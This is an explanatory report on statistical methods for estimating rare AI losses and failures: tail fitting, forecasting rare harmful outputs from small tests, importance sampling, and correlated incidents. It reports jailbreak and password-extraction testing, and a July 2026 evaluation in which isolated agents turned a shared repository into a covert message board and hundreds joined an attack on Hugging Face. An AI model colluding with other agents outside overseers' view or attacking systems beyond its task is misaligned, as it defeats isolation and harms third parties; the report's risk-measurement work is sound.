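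The operator would have to record about 2,000 incidents to get 20 above the threshold. To estimate the shape parameter to within 0.1, it would need around 860 losses above the threshold, or 86,000 incidents in total. Incident costs would also have to come from the same distribution throughout, which is unlikely for a technology that changes every few months.

### Choosing a threshold and fitting the tail

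The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. Analysts usually look for a suitable threshold on a plot. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) describes parameter stability plots. The analyst fits the distribution at many thresholds and looks for a level above which the estimates stop drifting. With only a few dozen losses, random variation can easily hide a drift or make one appear where there is none.

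A second check is the Pareto quantile plot, which compares the logarithms of the losses with the values an exponential distribution would give. A Pareto tail appears as a straight line with a slope of ξ. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) includes such a plot for large marine liability claims, alongside estimates of ξ at different thresholds. The estimates run from 0.8 to 1.1, so it is unclear whether the mean is finite.

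Analysts often choose one threshold and then calculate intervals as if it had been known in advance. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) finds that such intervals contain the true value considerably less often than they should, and proposes carrying the uncertainty about the threshold into the final estimate. At a minimum, an assessor should report results for every threshold the plots support.

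The fitting method can also hide the danger. Matching the sample's mean and variance always gives a shape below 0.5. Probability-weighted moments, a popular method for small samples, always give a shape below 1. Both methods therefore assume that the mean is finite. Maximum likelihood has no such ceiling, but its estimates can be erratic with 20 losses. A Bayesian prior on the shape can steady them, but it will then strongly influence the answer.

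Unsettled claims also bias estimates downward. Albrecher and Beirlant note that liability claims can take decades to settle, and that a reinsurer may never learn the full size of a claim that exceeded its limit. The amount paid so far is only a minimum, so an analyst who enters it as the final cost will make the tail look thinner than it is.

After fitting the tail, the assessor needs an upper bound on the extrapolated loss as well as a best estimate. In the example with 20 large losses and a shape of 0.5, the best estimate of the one-in-a-million loss is 199. A standard approximation that allows for errors in both shape and scale puts the 95% upper confidence bound at about 8,000, which is about 40 times the best estimate. The mean has no finite upper bound at that confidence level, because the upper bound on the shape is 1.05.

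### Caps on losses

Real losses can't be infinite. A war, for example, can't kill more people than are alive. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) shows how to use a known maximum to calculate a finite mean, even when the fitted shape parameter is above 1.

The estimate may depend heavily on the cap placed on losses. In the example with units of $100,000, if the shape is 1 and any loss that would exceed the cap is counted as equal to it, raising the cap from $100 million to $100 billion raises the mean of losses above the threshold from about $0.8 million to $1.5 million. With a shape of 1.35, the same change raises the mean from about $1.7 million to $11 million.

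Analysts sometimes estimate the cap from recorded losses. Albrecher and Beirlant do this for German floods from 1980 to 2013, measuring each year's losses as a share of the value of the country's buildings. On the quantile plot, the top 15 years fall away from the straight line, which suggests a maximum of 0.28%. Such an estimate may be useful for pricing insurance, but it isn't a physical limit, and a flood larger than any in those 34 years could exceed it. A conservative assessor should therefore prefer a cap that doesn't depend on the record. Albrecher and Beirlant also describe tempering, in which the tail thins out gradually instead of stopping at a fixed value.

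A spending limit enforced by the bank could cap an AI agent's direct payment losses, but an instruction not to spend too much could not, because the agent might ignore it. Contractual liability limits cap what the operator pays, and insurance limits cap what the insurer pays, but neither limits the harm to customers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while specialist insurers think the largest AI companies' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions.

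*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests using red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, to find the upper end of the severity distribution. If testers can make the agent send a customer's entire database to a stranger, the assessor must include that loss in the distribution. If they can't, they may still have missed the worst case.

### Severity data for AI harms

No insurer or researcher appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to the financial costs of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* states that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact dollar costs. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and warned against treating their growth rates as actuarial estimates of losses.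 *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses a public database of cyber incidents to check that its insurance model covers the main kinds of loss, but it does not use cyber or software records to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

The closest fit is for cyberattacks and software failures that affect several organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Insured losses don't show the full economic cost, so they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from that year. In the best-fitting power law, an event ten times as large is 5.5 times as rare. This corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.35, which implies an infinite mean. A lognormal distribution,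 which has a finite mean, fitted about as well.

Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data. They refitted the power law to 10,000 resampled datasets and found an average return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They put the loss from such an event at about $200 billion.

A planner should not read this average as an annual probability of 1 in 206, because some resampled datasets give return periods of thousands of years, which pull it up, just as slow growth rates make an average crossing date later. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a MOVEit-sized event happens every 4.2 years, and extrapolating from that with the best-fitting power law alone gives a return period of about 127 years. The model also predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit only once every 28 years, but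 by one estimate of MOVEit's cost, nine occurred between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses came before 2005, and that only one later event was ten times as costly as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

### Borrowing a distribution

Without AI loss data, an assessor can use data from a comparable industry. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes two methods. In the first, the assessor takes a distribution for an older technology, such as conventional warehouse robots, and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose ε and the shape of the Pareto distribution, and revise them as data arrive. In the second, the assessor assumes the AI system starts with the same distribution as the process it replaces, then refits it to the AI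 system's own record and tests whether the fit is still good.

Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated delivery business, not on real AI losses. The approach's main weakness is that new data correct the ordinary part of the distribution long before they correct the tail. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the operator has a 37% chance of seeing no extreme failure in its first 1,000 observations. The model could therefore pass the goodness-of-fit test even if the experts' estimate of the tail is badly wrong.

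Published shapes from other fields are at least a guide to what is plausible. Most of those in the table are the inverses of tail indices from studies cited in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024).

| Type of loss | Shape |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Wind catastrophes | About 1.4 |
| Cyber events with several victims (by number of victims) | About 1.35 |
| Earthquakes | 0.7 to 1.7 |
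| Fire claims from one reinsurance broker | About 1 |
| Marine liability claims | 0.8 to 1.1 |

This is not a representative sample, since *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* selected examples of extremely heavy tails. Even so, an assessor who gives AI losses a shape of 0.3 should explain why they would be so much less extreme than cyber losses. A borrowed distribution may also be too optimistic if it covers losses at one company at a time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could reach many companies at once. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

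A theoretical model might also suggest the shape of the tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers a quantity that fluctuates near a critical value, such as the computing power given to a system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below the critical value there is no loss, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. A large loss requires a crossing, so the probability of a large loss is at most the probability of a crossing, whatever the shape of the tail.

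Perrier also argues that the losses can have a Pareto-like tail, but crossing the critical value is not enough to produce one. In one of the paper's examples, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. If the loss is proportional to the jump, it has a Pareto tail only if the fluctuating quantity has one too. If that quantity follows a bell curve, extreme losses are far rarer. Perrier does not fit the model to data or specify what the quantity would be in a real AI system.

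### Useful extrapolation or false precision

Henderson and colleagues make the best case for extrapolating. Seismologists can estimate how often a region will have an earthquake larger than any on record without knowing where or how it will start, because the frequencies of smaller earthquakes follow a regular pattern. If cyber losses also follow a regular pattern, insurers can estimate how much capital to hold without predicting the next attack. A planner who refuses to extrapolate still has to choose a figure, and may use the largest loss so far, although a longer record would probably include a larger one. A fitted tail at least makes the assumptions visible, and a reviewer can change the shape parameter from 0.5 to 1 and see how the estimate changes.

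*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case against relying on past losses. It argues that nobody can list all the frontier AI events that need probabilities. Drug regulators, by contrast, know what liver damage is, even if they don't know how often a new drug will cause it. A record of chatbots giving bad refund advice contains no information about an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. Extreme value theory assumes that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones, and if they don't, more data of the same kind won't fix the problem.

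The recent history of AI harms supports this objection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts two cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In a 2025 lawsuit, a solar company alleged that false claims by Google's AI search had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A tail fitted to chatbot refund disputes would have been little help in estimating a loss like the second.

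Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. Both teams would repeat the work regularly. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency, because underwriters would have to assign low probabilities to implausible stories. But those probabilities are still judgements, and the method leaves out any scenario that nobody imagines.

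*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very limited data, and attributes this partly to extensive inspections and dedicated engineering staff. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is better evidence for expert judgement about how a system can fail than for fitting curves to a short list of losses.

Extrapolation is most defensible for larger versions of harms that have already happened many times. For accidental data deletion, the operator of the agent service could use a distribution from ordinary software failures, try shape parameters up to at least 1, and cap the loss at the cost of losing every customer's data. The result would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems, so the operator would need a separate scenario for that and should treat the fitted figure as a minimum for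 its worst possible loss.

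## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from small tests

Before releasing a new version of its agent, the operator might run it on 1,000 test tasks. If the agent passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 1,000 tasks, which would allow 30,000 incidents in next year's 10 million tasks. The difference in scale between testing and real use is even larger for a public chatbot that answers billions of queries a day. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts.

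A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. A test that runs each query once and records a pass or a fail can't distinguish a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that fails once in a trillion. Measuring each query's probability of failure shows how close a model came to failing, even when it passed every test.

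### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*. The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure *p* for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The score can take any value, so extending a line of scores can never give a probability above 1.
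3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. Of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 should reach the highest score and about 1 in 100 the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares against the scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the highest score then follows. It assumes that the tail of the scores has a shape of zero, as the previous section uses the term.

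Suppose the operator measures, for each of 1,000 test tasks, the probability that the agent deletes data nobody asked it to delete. The probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for the tenth riskiest task and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the scores of the tasks ranked between them lie on a straight line. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as tasks become ten times rarer, and extending the line shrinks it by another third for each further factor of ten. The riskiest task in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 10 million would have a probability of 16%.

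Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. For next year's 10 million tasks, the forecast is 16%.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the line gives 1 task in 2.6 million, or about four next year.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if each query runs once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If the less risky 99% of tasks add almost nothing, the average of *p* is 1.3 per million. The operator should then expect 13 incidents next year, so at least one is almost certain.

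About 60% of those 13 incidents would come from tasks on which the agent fails less than once in 100 attempts. An operator that looked only for tasks that reliably cause incidents would miss most of the risk. The forecast is consistent with the agent's record, since an agent with this failure rate has a 77% chance of completing 200,000 tasks without an incident.

### How accurate the forecasts were

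For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They took test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same source. They did this for two Claude models and their base models. Their method fits a line to the ten riskiest test queries, and for comparison they also fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln *p* for all the test queries.

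| | Line through the top ten | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, so 1.7 is a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250. The lognormal does worse because typical queries determine its shape but reveal little about the riskiest ones.

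The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average log error of 1.7, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.4, a factor of more than 2,000. The average log error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

Most of these results use the probability that a model gives one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. This probability understates the risk because a model can word the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average log error was only 0.17, though the elicitation probabilities were much higher than in the main results.

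The method had a smaller advantage when nobody was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and measured how likely it was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. When no probability in the test exceeded 50%, the method's forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the lognormal.

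In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the line to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They identify two ways this can happen. The scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of query. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's tasks involves an unusual type of database on which it often fails. A test of 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of including no such task, but the agent will meet about 1,000 of them next year. The line would then describe only the other tasks, even if it fitted them well.

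### Putting an upper bound on the forecast

Even a perfectly fitted line would usually be too low for the riskiest query. The line gives the level that one query in *n* exceeds on average. The chance that none of *n* queries exceeds it is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%, so the riskiest query will be above the line about 63% of the time. The operator can cut this to 5% by reading the line at 20 times the planned number of tasks, which raises the worst-query forecast in the example from 16% to 34%.

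Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only 34% of cases, partly because the fitted lines tend to be too steep. Schwarzer and Niekum trace the steepness to step 3. On a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is on average rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the method overestimates how common it is and predicts that scores will rise faster than they do. This bias is in the safe direction, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that its size varies too much to serve as a safety margin. A 34% chance of an underestimate is also far above the 5% usually required for this kind of decision.

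The slope of the line is the larger source of error because it depends on only ten scores. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work, but an operator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling its test tasks, as METR did for time horizons. The operator refits the line to each resample and takes the 95th percentile of the forecasts as an upper bound. This bound may be too low, since no resample can contain a score above the highest one in the test.

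If the tail is straight, the operator can calculate a bound instead. The amounts by which the nine highest scores exceed the tenth follow an exponential distribution, and the 95% upper bound on their true mean is 1.92 times their average. In the example, this gives a slope only about 1.7 times that of the fitted line, because the fitted line is already steeper than the average implies. The exponent then shrinks by about half, instead of a third, each time tasks become ten times rarer.

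| Tasks | Worst-task probability, fitted line | Worst-task probability, upper bound | Expected incidents, fitted line | Expected incidents, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 17% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 41% | 1.3 | 14 |
| 10 million | 16% | 64% | 13 | 140 |

The upper bound of 140 incidents is ten times the central forecast and close to the bound of 150 from the clean log. The 1,000 tests therefore give about as tight a bound as 200,000 tasks in real use, but the test bound, unlike the one from the log, depends on the tail being straight. With 100,000 test tasks on the same line, the upper bound would fall to about 25, because the operator would not have to extrapolate as far.

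Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 tests to 10 million tasks is a factor of 10,000, and nobody has checked whether the straight line holds that far out.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The worked example assumed that the operator could measure a probability of 1 in a million. Measuring it by running each task repeatedly would take millions of attempts per task. *Importance sampling* reduces that number by sampling from an altered model that produces harmful answers more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

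Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the elicitation probability of a query from *k* answers as

(1/*k*) × Σ *h*ᵢ × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give answer *x*ᵢ, and *Q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the altered model would. The term *h*ᵢ is 1 if a separate judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

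In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also tested five fairly small models with published weights on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, sampling 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer: 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
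| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answers in the table use the most likely word at each step, so they don't show what a model does only occasionally. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on single answers, but with repeated sampling Llama gave harmful answers to more of the requests than Qwen did.

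Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An operator that tests only one wording of each task could therefore badly underestimate the highest elicitation probability. If it tests several, it should resample whole tasks, keeping each task's wordings together, as METR does with families of related tasks.

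Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Also, if the rewordings were split at random, nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups.

Importance sampling estimates are correct on average, but an estimate will usually be too low if the altered model rarely gives one kind of harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives two kinds, each once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives the first kind often but the second no more often than before. With 500 samples, there is a 95% chance that the second kind never appears, and the estimate will then be about half the true probability. A conservative assessor should repeat the estimate with several differently altered models and investigate any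 disagreement.

The method of Angell and colleagues also needs access to the model's weights, which an operator that rents its model from a developer doesn't have. They tested it only on single replies. For an agent that takes many steps, the correction multiplies together the ratios from every step, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

Other researchers have tried different ways of reaching rare failures:

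- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, search among a model's possible answers for increasingly unusual ones. They demonstrated this on a small model that writes children's stories, with readability as the quantity of interest.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's replies. They find a level of severity that a fixed share of prompts exceeds, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. If the share is one in ten, three rounds reach a 1-in-1,000 event.

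Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often the leading models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But they built their prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and they state that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models and don't estimate rates in real use.

A search that finds no failures may have been a poor search. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimation methods on small models, using outputs with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Their own method did best overall when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends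 to overestimate could beat it. The choice of method therefore depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, as does the choice of quantile.

### Training models to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common tasks is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

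A model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous, for instance by failing more often on common tasks until its failure rate on them matched its rate on rare ones. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that should lower a task's risk score.

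Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a game in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. Unusually strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which reduces the typical error to about an eighth of its original size. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

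The advantage was less clear in a second setting, where an agent crosses a grid with rare traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. After Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast for its past errors, the factor was 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

This training requires the developer to score a deployment-sized set of tasks, so it is worthwhile mainly when the developer will need many later forecasts from small tests. The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version left the model almost unchanged and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, but cut the squared error by a factor of only about 3. All the language models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

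Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. An operator would need a similar check that played no part in the training. The operator would also need an upper bound, because the training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and so aims for an accurate central forecast.

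### Estimates in developers' reports

OpenAI already publishes forecasts of how often its models will misbehave, based on the replayed conversations described in the first section. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. It states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the agent service would have 50 incidents next year.

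The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, estimates that about 0.056% of replies would potentially break the company's harassment rules before other safeguards act. It warns that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, 0.01% of cases reached the second-highest level of severity and none reached the highest. If the simulation had 120,000 cases, as a related OpenAI experiment did, the rule of three would still allow the most severe behaviour in up to 1 in 40,000 cases.

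In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This comparison is based on failures that occurred in the simulation. No developer appears to have published a forecast that extrapolates from elicitation probabilities to failures too rare to appear in a released model's tests.

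Williams and colleagues suggest extending the simulations to rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for their overrepresentation. This is importance sampling applied to queries instead of answers. They caution that it would still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things users never asked of the old one. If the new version of the agent can edit live databases and the old one couldn't, no replayed task will involve that ability, so the operator has to write test tasks for it.

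## Checking the assumptions and allowing for a wrong model

The 95% confidence in the agent service's bound of 150 incidents accounts only for the possibility that, by chance, unusually few incidents occurred during the logged period. The true confidence could be far below 95% if incidents are not independent, the log is incomplete, the failure rate changes, or next year's tasks differ from this year's. A worst-case prior doesn't fix this, because it relies on the same model of how incidents arise.

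### Incidents that come in clusters

Suppose the 200,000 tasks came from 2,000 customers with 100 tasks each. Each customer's tasks form a cluster that shares data and permissions, so a setting that leads to one wrongful deletion may well lead to more. The *intra-cluster correlation*, *r*, measures how strongly outcomes within a cluster are related. For rare incidents, it is roughly the chance that a task causes an incident given that another task in its cluster did.

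With *m* tasks per cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to 1965 work on surveys. With clusters of 100 and an *r* of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 200,000 tasks count as about 18,300 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1,600 incidents next year instead of 150.

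This is only a rough guide when the log contains no incidents. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the design effect is an approximation for variances, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which the failure rate varies from cluster to cluster. With the same *r*, the clean log is equivalent to about 46,000 independent tasks under that model, which allows about 650 incidents.

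The two figures differ because they are based on different assumptions about how incidents cluster. In both cases, data from 2,000 customers without an incident cannot rule out about 150 affected customers among next year's 100,000. If all affected customers have the same number of incidents, each has 10.9. Under the beta-binomial model, they average 4.4 incidents, with about half having one or two and a few having dozens. When incidents are rare and *r* is known, the bound from the design effect is never too low.

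The operator can't estimate *r* from a log with no serious incidents. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which measure how far scores in the same cluster deviate together from the average. If every score is the same, as in this log, the standard error is zero. The operator therefore has to estimate clustering from minor incidents. Suppose it has recorded 40, four from each of ten customers. The design effect is then about 4, because each incident comes from a customer that has had four. If serious incidents cluster to the same degree, the bound rises from 150 to 600.

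*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling groups with different rates in this calculation makes the difference between them look like correlation. Customers with databases may have more incidents than customers with calendars, so the operator should calculate the design effect within each group first.

Evaluators of language models often sample many answers to the same prompt, so their data come in clusters. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models name individuals in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

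### One cause, many incidents

A bad software update could affect every task the agent is running, whoever the customer is. All the tasks then belong to one cluster. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that the effective sample size of a single cluster can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between its observations, however many there are. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would limit the log to the equivalent of 10,000 independent tasks.

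A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how large such a cluster can be. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents noticed traces of others in a package repository that they all used, and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, METR found that nine of the agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

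If a batch of the same size had run without an incident the week before, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of only three attackers for this one. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed the problem either, because they influenced one another through the shared repository.

For causes like this, the operator can use weeks as the unit of exposure instead of tasks. If its 200,000 tasks took 39 weeks and no shared failure occurred, the rule of three gives an upper bound of four such failures for the next year. Each could affect every task running at the time. The operator should also list what its agents share, such as a model, a memory store or a set of passwords, and separate what it can.

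### When more clean tests lower confidence

An assessor may suspect that test results are correlated without being able to measure how strongly. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that if the assessor states this doubt as a probability and takes the worst case consistent with it, more failure-free testing can eventually lower the confidence the assessor can justify.

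Suppose the operator again starts with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per million, and wants to claim that it is at most 10 per million. The table compares the operator's confidence in that claim when it assumes that outcomes are independent with its confidence when it allows a 1% chance that they are positively correlated.

| Clean tasks | Confidence if tasks are independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt about independence |
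|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 200,000 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| 450,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 3 million | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 5 million | Over 99.9% | 38% |

In the worst case, the 1% belongs to an unsafe agent whose tasks all succeed or all fail together. If its first task succeeds, so do all the rest, so a longer log adds no evidence against this possibility. An agent whose tasks fail independently, at a rate of one in a million, has only a 0.7% chance of completing 5 million without an incident. A log that clean is more likely if something is hiding the failures. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unusually easy or that the procedure for detecting failures may be broken.

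A small doubt about an assumption can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure probability. In one example, a system has passed 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound is 47 per million. A 0.35% doubt about that assumption raises the bound to 1 in 10.

Confidence falls in the table because the operator gave no credit for rates below 1 per million. If the operator had instead been 90% confident that the agent never fails, confidence would level off at about 98.9%. A few failures can also help, because they show that outcomes are not all tied together. However, the assessor then needs many more successes to regain confidence.

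A log may show no failures because the monitoring missed them or because the tests were too easy. Running more of the same tests won't resolve this doubt. The operator can plant test incidents to check the monitoring and add harder tasks to check the difficulty of the tests. Each check that passes makes one of these explanations less plausible.

### A clean record for the previous model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into a well-protected system without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out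 of 12.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had made 12 attempts and failed them all, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 22%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes put the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 76%. A correct bound for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore still be useless as a forecast for GPT-6 Astra.

A zero for one model therefore sets no upper limit for its successor unless the assessor can justify a link between the two. For ordinary failures, the link might be evidence that an update made nothing worse. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent assumption is usually false, because developers try to make each model more capable than the last. Expert judgement can also underestimate the next model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

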